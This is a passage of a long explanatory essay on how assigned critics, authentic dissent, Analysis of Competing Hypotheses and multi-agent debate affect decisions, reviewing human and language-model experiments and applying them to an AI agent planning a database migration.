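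Organisations often consider very few options. Paul Nutt, a management researcher, reconstructed hundreds of decisions with the help of the managers involved and found that in most cases the organisation had seriously examined only one option. Kathleen Eisenhardt's 1989 study of eight microcomputer companies found that the firms that decided fastest considered more alternatives than the slower firms, often several at the same time.

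It's hard to tell from such studies whether the extra options improved the decisions, because a company with plenty of time and money can both examine more options and survive more mistakes. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, also point out that when people are asked afterwards how much a group disagreed, their theories about what makes a group successful may influence their answers. Similarly, a manager whose project failed may remember having had no other choice. The count also depends on whom the researcher asks. TSB's planners had considered moving customers in stages, but its board never saw that as an option, so the same migration could count as a decision with one option or two.

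### The case against playing a part

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for a real one. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared someone who sincerely held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate, all making the same arguments. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know either way. Participants found more and better solutions with the sincere dissenter than with any of the devil's advocates.

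An earlier experiment by the same research group examined people's thoughts rather than their solutions. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of reasons supporting their first view. That extra thinking could leave a group more attached to a bad plan than before. An agent that answers each objection to the Sunday switch with another reason for switching on Sunday would be doing much the same thing.

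The devil's advocate was less effective even when participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, so insincerity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the assignment weakens the challenge by giving listeners an easy explanation for the disagreement. Nemeth told Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She thinks that meeting someone who believes something very different does more to make people rethink than anything that person says.

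In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth also writes that dissent leads people to search for more information, consider more alternatives and think more originally, even when the dissenting position is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are more cautious about such results. They point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better, and that a differing opinion may affect one person differently from a group that has to discuss it and decide.

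Two experiments compared real and assigned dissent in groups. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey formed three-person groups from 201 employees and managers. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favoured option. Confidence helped to explain the results, presumably because people who are less sure of an option have more reason to check it. A less one-sided search for information may or may not lead to a better choice.

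In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied escalation, the tendency to continue with a failing course of action or even put more into it. Groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that used a devil's advocate and whose members had started with different preferences. The devil's advocate may have worked by making existing disagreement harder to ignore. If so, a unanimous group would gain little from using one.

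Nemeth does recommend one exercise that doesn't require a dissenter. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, after staff have researched a stock and decided to buy it, they spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get. It is also close to self-critique, because the firm argues against its own decision. But writing and defending the memo is much more demanding than asking a model to add a paragraph of objections. Nemeth describes one firm's practice and does not compare the results with decisions made without a memo.

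### When members already disagree

Real dissenters usually differ from the majority in more than their opinion. They may know something the others don't, and one of them may already favour the right option. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed an experiment with 135 three-person groups to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of disagreement itself.

Students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as a long-distance pilot. Each candidate had ten attributes. The best candidate, C, had seven good ones and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate. They saw all four good attributes and two bad ones for each weaker candidate, but three good and three bad for C. C therefore looked worse than the others to every student, and a group could find out that C was best only by pooling its members'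 information. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

The researchers asked the students for their preferences and used the answers to form groups. They told every group that one candidate was clearly the best given all the information, and that each member had some information the others lacked.

| Group at the start | Groups that chose C | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 | 7% |
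| Members disagree, but nobody prefers C | 12 of 46 | 26% |
| Members disagree, and one prefers C | 26 of 42 | 62% |
| Every member has the full information | 19 of 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong, which supports Nemeth's view. It made little difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed. But the effect of disagreement alone is statistically fragile. If one more of the like-minded groups had chosen C, the effect would not have been significant at the usual 5% level. An earlier experiment by Stasser and Titus, who introduced hidden profiles in 1985, had found no benefit. Their groups chose the best option 12% of the time when members had information that favoured different options, and 24% when it favoured the same one.

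Disagreement alone raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and having a member who already preferred C, the right candidate, raised it by another 36. In the database example, the equivalent of that member would be an engineer who already wants to move customers in stages. A critic who only attacks the Sunday switch would be more like a member who disagrees but prefers another wrong candidate.

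Videos of the discussions show how disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while like-minded groups talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. Members of one like-minded group stated their preferences, found that they agreed and stopped without exchanging any facts. The groups that disagreed also talked more about C, even when nobody preferred it, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions.

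A group might get some of that benefit without a dissenter by going through the facts about every option, including those nobody likes. The experiment didn't test this. It also gave every group the same list of four candidates, so the students never had to think of an option. The results are therefore stronger evidence about choosing fairly among known plans than about coming up with new ones.

### One model in both roles

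Assigned critics may work less well than real dissenters because listeners discount what they say, because they argue weakly, or because nobody in the group has different information. The first explanation fits Nemeth's experiments best. Weak arguments can't explain her results, since sincere and assigned critics made the same arguments. Differences in information matter most in hidden-profile experiments, where someone usually has to reveal a fact before the group can find the right answer.

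The explanations may apply differently when a model criticises its own plan, because the user controls what the planner knows about the source of the criticism. A planner could discount a critic labelled "devil's advocate", but the user can delete the label and present the objections in a new conversation without saying who wrote them. To test whether the label matters, an engineer could give the agent the same objections to the Sunday switch, once as an exercise and once as comments from the team that runs the new host, and see whether its recommendation changes. Tsui's experiments on hidden authorship suggest that concealing the source would help only a little.

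People seem willing to listen to a critic that obviously has no stake. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, added a devil's advocate based on OpenAI's GPT-4o to online discussions. The 12 groups each had three senior members and one junior, and the seniors expected to decide whether the junior got a bonus. About every eight messages, the model posted a counterargument. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the process and from 5.31 to 5.89 with the decision. Members did not feel significantly safer about speaking up.

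*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger follow-up experiment by the same researchers, with 96 people in 24 groups. Counterarguments from the model again increased satisfaction. In another version, the junior member could privately send the model an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Neither experiment scored the decisions against an independent standard, so participants may have enjoyed the criticism without making better decisions.

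#### Critics that change sides

A weak critic is a bigger problem in models than in Nemeth's experiments, because a model may not keep to the role at all. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, had models assess 30 political claims in English and 30 in German, with a fact-checking report on each. Some models had to criticize every claim, while others had to look charitably for what was reasonable in it. Each model assessed every claim five times, and the model Mistral Large judged which side each assessment took.

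Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the critical role. On the English claims, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the charitable role in 39% of its texts, compared with 67% for Mistral Large. When Claude departed from the role, it often argued the opposite side, while Mistral more often became neutral. The table shows how the results varied with the model's own rating of each claim's factual quality.

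| The model's rating of the claim | Claude stays charitable | Gemini stays critical |
|---|---|---|
| Selectively distorted | 0% | 78% |
| Opinion, or impossible to verify | 51% | 0% (two texts) |
| Largely plausible | 100% | 0% |

Gemini rated a claim as largely plausible or fully verified in 54 texts, and in all of them it ended up supporting the claim it was supposed to attack. Dietrich concludes that a model's assessment of the facts overrides its assigned role, and that changing the prompt can't completely prevent this.

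The results are probably less absolute than they look. The models themselves rated the claims, so a model that had abandoned the charitable role might also have given the claim a lower rating. The original instructions also put the fact-check above the role, and under them Claude stayed charitable in only 10% of texts. It reached 39% after Dietrich told it to look for a valid core even in claims that the facts contradicted. The comparison with Mistral is also weaker because Mistral Large classified its own texts. All three models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

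If models treat plans in the same way, an assigned critic will be least useful when the agent is confidently wrong. An agent that rates the Sunday switch highly may raise a few objections and then explain why the plan is sound. If told to defend a staged move that it rates poorly, it may list the drawbacks instead, so the staged move won't be a serious alternative. However, when a critic drops its role, the user learns something about how the model really rates the plan. Plans also differ from factual claims because a fact-check can't settle most of them. On English claims, Mistral kept to the charitable role most often when the research evidence was divided, in 79% of texts, but Claude did so in only 50% of texts on the same claims.

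Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, tested a setting closer to an agent's loop, with one model playing every character. The characters, such as an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, drafted a constitution for a community of AI agents and voted on each clause. An adversary called the Hegemon joined them in half of the 40 sessions. With models from two of the six families, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon voted for every clause. Its opening proposals were already as cooperative as the other characters', so it had not given in to pressure from them. In the Z-AI family, it voted against 94% of clauses.

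Mistral's model kept its assigned role better than Claude did in Dietrich's experiment, but it opposed nothing when it played the Hegemon in the other experiment. A tendency to agree could explain both results, since it would make a charitable role easier to play than a hostile one. This is only a guess, because the two experiments may have used different versions of the model. A user should check that a model can attack a plan before relying on it as a critic, even if it plays other roles well.

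Adding the Hegemon made no measurable difference to the themes of the constitutions or to how far they departed from existing law, even in the families where it opposed the others. With one vote out of six, the Hegemon could never defeat a clause. But in the human groups, even a lone dissenter who was wrong improved the decision by changing the discussion. Ricaud and Galushko found no similar effect, though they measured the content and novelty of the clauses and did not score how good each constitution was.

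The character who spoke first seems to have had much more influence than the others. The digital rights expert opened every session and supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a source, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular characters. The researchers attribute this to the speaking order, but the character's expertise may also have played a part, because the same character always went first. A cautious user could still let the author of the staged move speak before the author of the Sunday switch.

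#### Different information and different preferences

In the pilot experiment, each student had facts that the others lacked. When one model is both planner and critic, with the same weights and the same documents, neither copy has facts that the other lacks. Splitting the documents between them would recreate the students' problem for no benefit. The groups in which everyone had the full information all chose the right candidate, so it makes more sense to give every copy of the model all the information.

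That removes one reason for having a dissenter, but a model can still fail to use information it already has, as o4-mini did when it submitted a well-known riddle as new. Like the successful groups, a critic could list the facts for and against each plan, giving equal space to plans the agent hasn't recommended. For a staged move, the list would include that one customer's records rarely depend on another's, which wouldn't come up in a discussion only about export speeds. The model can do this by following a written procedure, without pretending to disagree. However, discussion can't supply information about how the new host will behave on Monday if there is none in the documents or the weights.

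A single model can come closer to having different preferences. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people which candidate they preferred, rather than assigning preferences, and then put people who disagreed into the same group. A user could do the same by requesting many plans in separate conversations and looking for one that proposes a staged move instead of copying everything and switching. The model can then argue for that plan in the conversation that produced it, where the plan is its own answer and the sentences that led to it are still in the context. This is not belief in the human sense, but it avoids asking the model to defend a position that its own output contradicts.

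The method depends on how often the model comes up with a different plan by itself. If 5% of its plans are to move customers in stages, a few dozen conversations will probably produce a dissenter. If all of its plans are to copy everything and then switch, the user can only assign the role of dissenter.

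## Competing hypotheses in intelligence analysis

Intelligence services have used both assigned critics and sincere dissenters, usually after a failure. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. It therefore believed that the Egyptian troops gathering near the Suez Canal were on exercise. After the war it set up a small devil's-advocate unit, whose staff write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment.

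The United States tried sincere dissent in 1976, when critics thought the CIA's annual estimates of Soviet forces understated the threat. George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, let panels of outsiders (Team B) write rival assessments using the same secret material as the agency's analysts (Team A). The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims, whose members already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did. Their report was also darker, and parts of it were badly wrong. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had fewer than half that many. They also treated the lack of evidence for a new submarine-detection system as a sign that the Soviets might already have one.

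Both arrangements produced a second opinion, but neither included a way to weigh it against the first. The CIA analyst Richards Heuer offered such a method in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), which describes the procedure of the same name (ACH). He thought warning analysts about their biases would not be enough. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence compares such biases to optical illusions, which persist even when the viewer knows about them. Formal techniques became much more common after the September 2001 attacks and the false reports of Iraqi weapons that preceded the 2003 invasion. A 2004 US law required agencies to use them, and ACH appears in both American and British handbooks.

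### The eight steps

According to Heuer, most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. But the same evidence often supports other answers just as well. Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) requires the analyst to compare all the answers at once.

A hypothesis in ACH is a possible explanation or outcome, not a plan, but the right plan often depends on the right explanation. Suppose the agent with the database rehearses the Sunday switch on Saturday and some test orders fail. If the new host is overloaded, moving customers in stages should help. If the copy is missing some records, the agent needs to copy them again. If the application sends queries that the new database can't run, neither remedy will work. The agent would go through these steps:

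1. List the hypotheses. Heuer recommends that people with different perspectives brainstorm as a group, and that nobody judge the ideas until they are all on the table.
2. List the evidence for and against each one. This includes the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that should have happened under a hypothesis but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
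4. Refine the matrix by rewording, adding or merging hypotheses and removing evidence that doesn't help to distinguish them.
5. Go down each column and try to disprove the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the likeliest.
6. Recheck the few pieces of evidence on which the conclusion depends.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the winner.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

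The third step matters most to Heuer because it shows which evidence is diagnostic, meaning it helps tell the hypotheses apart. A fever shows that a patient is ill but not with which illness. Likewise, the bare fact that some orders failed fits all three explanations.

Heuer also warns against dropping a hypothesis just because nothing supports it, since an opponent who hides something competently may leave nothing to find. The analyst should ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. But Team B's imagined submarine detector shows the risk of answering "no" too readily, because a hypothesis that predicts no evidence can survive almost any search.

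### Counting against calculating

The matrix below uses invented numbers for the failed rehearsal. Each number is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A minus marks an inconsistency, which here means a probability below 0.5.

| Evidence | Overloaded host | Incomplete copy | Incompatible queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share of orders fails as traffic rises | + (0.9) | − (0.05) | − (0.05) |
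| Processor use stays below 70% | − (0.4) | + (0.8) | + (0.8) |
| Failed orders usually fail again on a second try | − (0.4) | + (0.9) | + (0.9) |
| Most failures involve one type of order | − (0.4) | − (0.3) | + (0.8) |
| **Number of inconsistencies** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Probability from Bayes' theorem** | 59% | 11% | 30% |

By counting, incompatible queries win and the overloaded host comes last. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, puts the overloaded host first. If the pieces of evidence are independent once the true hypothesis is fixed, the probability of hypothesis $H_i$ after evidence $e_1,\dots,e_n$ is

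$$P(H_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)=\frac{P(H_i)\prod_j P(e_j\mid H_i)}{\sum_k P(H_k)\prod_j P(e_j\mid H_k)}.$$

With equal starting probabilities, only the products matter. They are 0.0576 for the overloaded host ($0.9\times0.4^3$), 0.0108 for the incomplete copy and 0.0288 for incompatible queries.

The methods disagree because the count gives the same weight to mild and severe surprises. An overloaded host makes three observations slightly unexpected, whereas incompatible queries make one very unlikely. Some versions of ACH allow a double minus for strong inconsistencies, but the scores here would then be 3, 3 and 2, and incompatible queries would still win with the lowest score.

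Base rates can change the answer again. If incompatible queries cause 60% of such failures and the other two problems cause 20% each, the calculation gives 56% for incompatible queries and 37% for the overloaded host. ACH has no step for base rates, so it would agree with the calculation in that case only by luck. Both methods can also count the same fact twice. The last two rows overlap, because a type of order that always fails will also fail on a second try.

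Heuer was less rigid than the counting rule suggests. He called the ranking rough, suggested putting probabilities in the cells when that would help, and told analysts to make the decision themselves rather than leave it to the matrix. Later versions are often more mechanical. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes a software tool that weights each inconsistency by the quality and relevance of the evidence and adds up the results, with consistent evidence scored as zero.

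### Experiments with ACH

In an early test of ACH, described in a 2000 paper, Air Force sergeant Robert Folker found that it had a significant advantage over less formal approaches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006). But *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) calls his results mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve one problem and not another.

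#### The explosion on the USS Iowa

Cheikes and colleagues tested whether analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They asked 24 employees of a research company to assess three possible explanations for a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa: sailors rammed the powder bags too hard, friction caused a spark, or a crew member planted a device. Half the participants used ACH. All of them read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

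In both groups, participants' confidence in an explanation predicted how strongly they thought the next evidence supported it, which should not happen if people judge evidence fairly. The combined correlation was 0.28 for ACH users and 0.36 for the others, and the difference was not significant. Participants mostly gave extra weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred, and seldom mistook contrary evidence for support.

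ACH seemed to help people who had never worked as analysts. Their correlation was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without it. Among experienced analysts the figures were 0.30 and 0.18, again not a significant difference. Each group had only five or seven people. ACH users also rated the evidence as they read, while the others rated it at the end.

The researchers had arranged the evidence so that friction looked weak at first but had the best support by the end. In both groups, careless ramming still had the most points after the last round. ACH users moved further towards friction, but the difference was not significant.

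#### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested ACH on a problem with a calculable answer. They randomly assigned 50 British analysts, with an average of 14 months in the job, to use ACH after half a day's training or to work however they liked. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, and which of those the man had. If the characteristics are independent, the most likely tribe has a probability of 46%.

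| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached the conclusion that their own working supported | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

People who used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) paid more attention to which evidence mattered, but they were no better at identifying the right tribe. They also often ignored each tribe's share of the population, which ACH doesn't cover.

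The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe in a questionnaire afterwards. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The average error per tribe, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 without ACH and 0.26 with it. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the results give little reason to think ACH did serious harm, but they show no sign of a benefit either. ACH users were much better at rating how useful each characteristic was. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a calculated measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the others. But their probabilities were no better, perhaps because adding up inconsistencies is a poor way to combine evidence.

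#### Vaguer evidence

Real intelligence seldom comes with exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates, none recruited as analysts, six cases about whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that used words such as "likely", plus two informants with standard codes for reliability. Participants first said what probability each word or code conveyed to them, so the researchers could compare each person's final judgement with the one their own numbers implied.

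ACH didn't bring people any closer to the implied answers. Both groups stayed much nearer to 50% than their own numbers warranted. The six cases formed three mirror-image pairs, in which the same evidence pointed to the opposite conclusion, so a consistent person would swap the two probabilities. ACH users missed this standard by an average of 0.22 and the others by 0.18, a difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH users also tended to score uninformative claims as support for whatever the informant had asserted. Evidence that participants considered no better than a coin toss had about a third of the effect of evidence they considered certain.

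Whitesmith's *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) describes a 2016 experiment that used a more realistic case, a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. The version of ACH that British analysts learned at the time had no significant effect on confirmation bias, and it did not reduce serial position effects, in which the order of the evidence changes the conclusion.

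#### The matrix by itself

A later experiment by some of the tribe researchers, with 161 students and staff at a British university, varied only the layout of the information. People were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence when each hypothesis had its own row than when it had its own column, as in ACH. A row may make it easier to consider everything about one hypothesis before moving to the next.

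The same researchers gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets problems designed to reveal how they used evidence. About 66% balanced evidence for and against each hypothesis. Only 19% relied on supporting evidence alone, the habit ACH is meant to correct, and 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, as ACH recommends. Nearly everyone who balanced the evidence changed their answer when its credibility changed, but only a third of those who used contrary evidence alone did so, though that group had just nine people. Relying on contrary evidence alone may have made people less responsive to the quality of the evidence.

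### Correcting and pooling the answers

The probabilities from the tribe experiment could be improved without retraining the analysts. If an analyst gives four tribes 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%, and subtracting five points from each brings it to 100%. When the researchers made the smallest change needed for each analyst's numbers to add up correctly, the average error fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the corrected numbers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, and averaging those of only two or three gave most of that further improvement.

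Some of this improvement would occur without any insight from the analysts. The same correction reduced the average error of random numbers from 0.33 to 0.21, and averaging many of them reduced it further by pulling every estimate towards the middle. But averaging the analysts' judgements also improved their ranking of the tribes, while averaging random numbers did not improve the ranking. So the analysts had some knowledge that showed more clearly in the group's answers than in any one person's.

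Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) may make pooling people's judgements less useful. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method based on Bayes' theorem. Karvetski and Mandel report that people's pooled judgements were more accurate before they used ACH than afterwards, and that the gap grew with the size of the group. This may be because a shared procedure leads people to make the same errors.

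### Replies from the defence

Defenders can argue that these experiments tested poor use of ACH. Only five of the 25 trained analysts in the tribe experiment followed the rule to rely on inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 added up evidence for and against. Their half-day of training may have been too short. But Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. They also note that a British defence handbook departs from the method by instructing analysts to score how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis and add up the scores. The analysts who broke the rule also used information that they would have had to discard to follow it.

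Another reply is that real problems are messier than ones about fictional tribes. The researchers answer that a method which fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a harder one. The graffiti and Iraq experiments also used messier evidence. *Predicting Serial Position Effects* reviewed earlier research and found no compelling evidence that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis. Still, an analyst who follows a subject for months may need a written matrix just to remember the evidence, and an experiment that lasts a morning can't measure that benefit.

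The best argument for ACH may be that it leaves a record. Heuer promised a sound process and an audit trail, though not correct answers, so that people who disagree can find the cell they disagree about. A manager could object that a processor at 70% in the matrix above hardly counts against an overloaded host, which is more productive than saying "I don't believe it". But an audit trail is useful only if it matches the reasoning. Nine of the 25 ACH users in the tribe experiment reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix, and only one applied the scoring scale consistently.

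### Hypotheses that nobody listed

These experiments provide very little evidence about finding alternatives, because the researchers supplied the tribes, the causes of the explosion and the two kinds of suspect. ACH mostly governs what analysts do after they have listed the hypotheses. For the listing itself, which is the first step, it relies on a group of people with different views because, as Heuer notes from Charles Gettys's research, people are poor at thinking of every possibility.

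Heuer's own example shows how much depends on that step. In 1998 India tested a nuclear weapon after American intelligence had seen no indication that a test was coming. With ACH, he writes, one hypothesis would "certainly have been" that India was planning a test and hiding the preparations. But he was writing with hindsight. If nobody had suggested that hypothesis at the time, analysts would have spent the remaining seven steps comparing the wrong explanations.

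The hypotheses for the failed rehearsal also omit a possibility, that one type of order locks a table that other orders need. More traffic would then cause more waiting and more failures, while the processor stayed partly idle. Orders of that type would keep failing and would account for most of the failures. Suppose each of the four observations has a probability of 0.8 under this explanation. Even if the explanation starts at only 10%, with 30% for each of the others, its probability after the four observations is 58%, and that of the overloaded host falls from 59% to 25%. The earlier percentages added to 100% only because the calculation assumed that the list was complete.

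The matrix did contain a clue, since each of the three hypotheses conflicted with at least one observation. An analyst who noticed this in the fourth step, when ACH allows new hypotheses, might have started looking for a fourth explanation. The conflicts also show that this explanation must account for failures that depend on both the traffic and the type of order, but the analyst would still have to think of the lock.

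#### Crossing the drivers

Other techniques are meant to generate hypotheses for the list. In one common method, analysts choose two uncertain factors, or drivers, that will shape the outcome, place them on crossed axes, and describe a scenario for each of the four quadrants. For the database, the drivers could be whether the new host can carry all the traffic and whether the old host remains available after Monday. The Sunday switch does well whenever the new host can carry the traffic. If it can't but the old host is still available, a staged move looks much better. If it can't and the old host is gone, the company needs more capacity before it moves anyone.

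Crossing drivers is similar to SimpleStrat, the prompting method described earlier, but it divides circumstances into groups rather than possible answers. The agent therefore has to imagine a situation in which its favourite plan fails before it looks for another plan. The result depends on which drivers the agent picks, just as SimpleStrat's result depends on its questions.

A related method combines possible answers to basic questions. An analyst investigating an attack might list who could have done it, what they could have done and why, then consider every combination. For the failed orders, the agent could pair each part of the system (application, database or network) with each kind of problem (load, data or settings), which gives nine combinations. Pairing "application" with "load" could lead the agent to consider the lock. Several of the other combinations will be implausible, and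 the agent can discard them.

There is little evidence on whether such techniques produce better lists. Dhami and colleagues describe two studies by Kretz and others that did count hypotheses, with 27 junior engineers who had no experience as analysts. People using ACH did not consistently generate more hypotheses than people using either of two other techniques, but the sample was very small and neither of the other techniques was designed for testing hypotheses. When the political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts to imagine many possible futures, each future seemed more likely to them once they had pictured it in detail, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Scenarios may therefore be more useful for listing possibilities than for judging how likely they are. An agent that uses scenarios to list explanations should estimate the probabilities separately and check their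 total.

### One model filling in every cell

These experiments all tested people, so they are only indirect evidence about a model. A model might avoid some of the problems, since tedium is unlikely to stop it from filling in twelve cells, and it may follow the scoring rule that most of the trained analysts ignored. Bohnet and colleagues' critic did well on block puzzles when it had to apply written rules one at a time, and marking one piece of evidence against one hypothesis is a similarly narrow task. Marking row by row could also stop an agent from counting evidence that fits every hypothesis as support for the one it already favours.

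An agent has less reason than a person to use ACH's counting rule, because it can do the Bayesian calculation just as quickly, estimating the probability of each observation under each hypothesis and including base rates. However, the result may be less precise than it looks. If the model underestimates every probability in the overloaded-host column of the matrix above by 20%, the product of the column's four cells falls by 59%, and incompatible queries become the most likely explanation.

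Errors in separate cells would partly cancel if they were unrelated, but one mistaken belief can affect a whole column. If the agent trusts the new host's advertised capacity, it will slightly underestimate the likelihood of each sign of overload. Twelve cells are then closer to one judgement than to twelve independent ones. Dhami and colleagues describe a related problem in people. In an experiment by Convertino and others, nine three-person groups of students used a collaborative version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted in every kind of group and was stronger in groups whose members started with similar beliefs. A model that fills in the whole matrix may be especially prone to this bias, because the same beliefs inform every judgement.

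Asking for each row in a new conversation, without naming the favoured hypothesis, would at least prevent one mark from influencing the next. It would also stop the agent from choosing an answer first and filling in the matrix to match. An engineer can pool several estimates of the same cell, which reduces noise but not bias, and correct any final probabilities that don't add up to 100%.

Mirror-image cases like those Karvetski and Mandel used would be a good test of the marks. The engineer could describe a second rehearsal in which the evidence for two explanations is exactly reversed, and check that the scores change to match. If they don't, the marks reflect something other than the agent's view of the evidence. This test can't reveal a hypothesis missing from the matrix. To find one, the agent could look for observations that none of its hypotheses predicts well and try to explain those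 first, in a conversation that doesn't contain the original list.

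## Debate between copies of one model and between different models

In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. The instances can be copies of one model or different models. Plans requested in separate conversations, by contrast, are written without reference to one another.

The method dates from 2023, when Du and colleagues reported that it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better at arithmetic, factual questions and writing biographies. As *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes the protocol, each instance first answers alone. In every later round, it reads the others' latest answers and keeps or changes its own. If the question has a definite answer, a majority vote at the end decides the result.

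Suppose three copies of the agent plan the database move. Two propose the Sunday switch, and the third proposes moving customers in stages. In the next round, the third copy reads two arguments for the Sunday switch, while each of the others reads one argument for it and one for the staged move. The copies might then agree on the plan with the better argument, or they might agree on the Sunday switch just because more of them proposed it.

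### A debate or a plain vote

A debate could improve results just by collecting several answers. To separate this effect from that of the exchange between copies, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers. It used seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine and formal logic. The table gives the average accuracy, using the best result from debates of two, three and five rounds.

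| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, each copy reads all the others | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, each copy reads only some of the others | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate, a central copy combines the answers | 66.7% | 60.9% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote was more accurate than every kind of debate and used less compute. When each copy of Qwen read all the others' responses, average accuracy fell with more discussion, from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

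With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over debate comes from the arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and the debate with the highest average score got 76%. On the other six benchmarks, that debate averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. With Llama, the vote still leads by more than two points when arithmetic is excluded. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and the best debate were within about one point on all four benchmarks tested. So the results are good evidence that a vote does about as well as a debate, but weaker evidence that debating does harm.

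Earlier studies may have favoured debate partly because their scoring programs missed some answers. To score a long reply, a program has to find the final answer in it. With an older scoring program, Qwen scored 75.3% on school mathematics with debate and 67.0% with the vote. When Choi and colleagues had the model write its answer in a fixed format, it scored 88.7% with debate and 94.0% with the vote.

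### Why an exchange may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a simple model of belief. Each copy has a count for every possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. When it reads another copy's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer.

Suppose a copy has a count of $\alpha_1$ for the right answer and a total count of $A$, so its belief in the right answer is $p = \alpha_1/A$. It then reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief is

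$$p' = \frac{\alpha_1 + c}{A + n}.$$

If the answers come from identical copies, each is right with probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Since $\alpha_1 = pA$,

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A+n} = p.$$

A sequence like this, whose expected next value is always its present value, is called a martingale.

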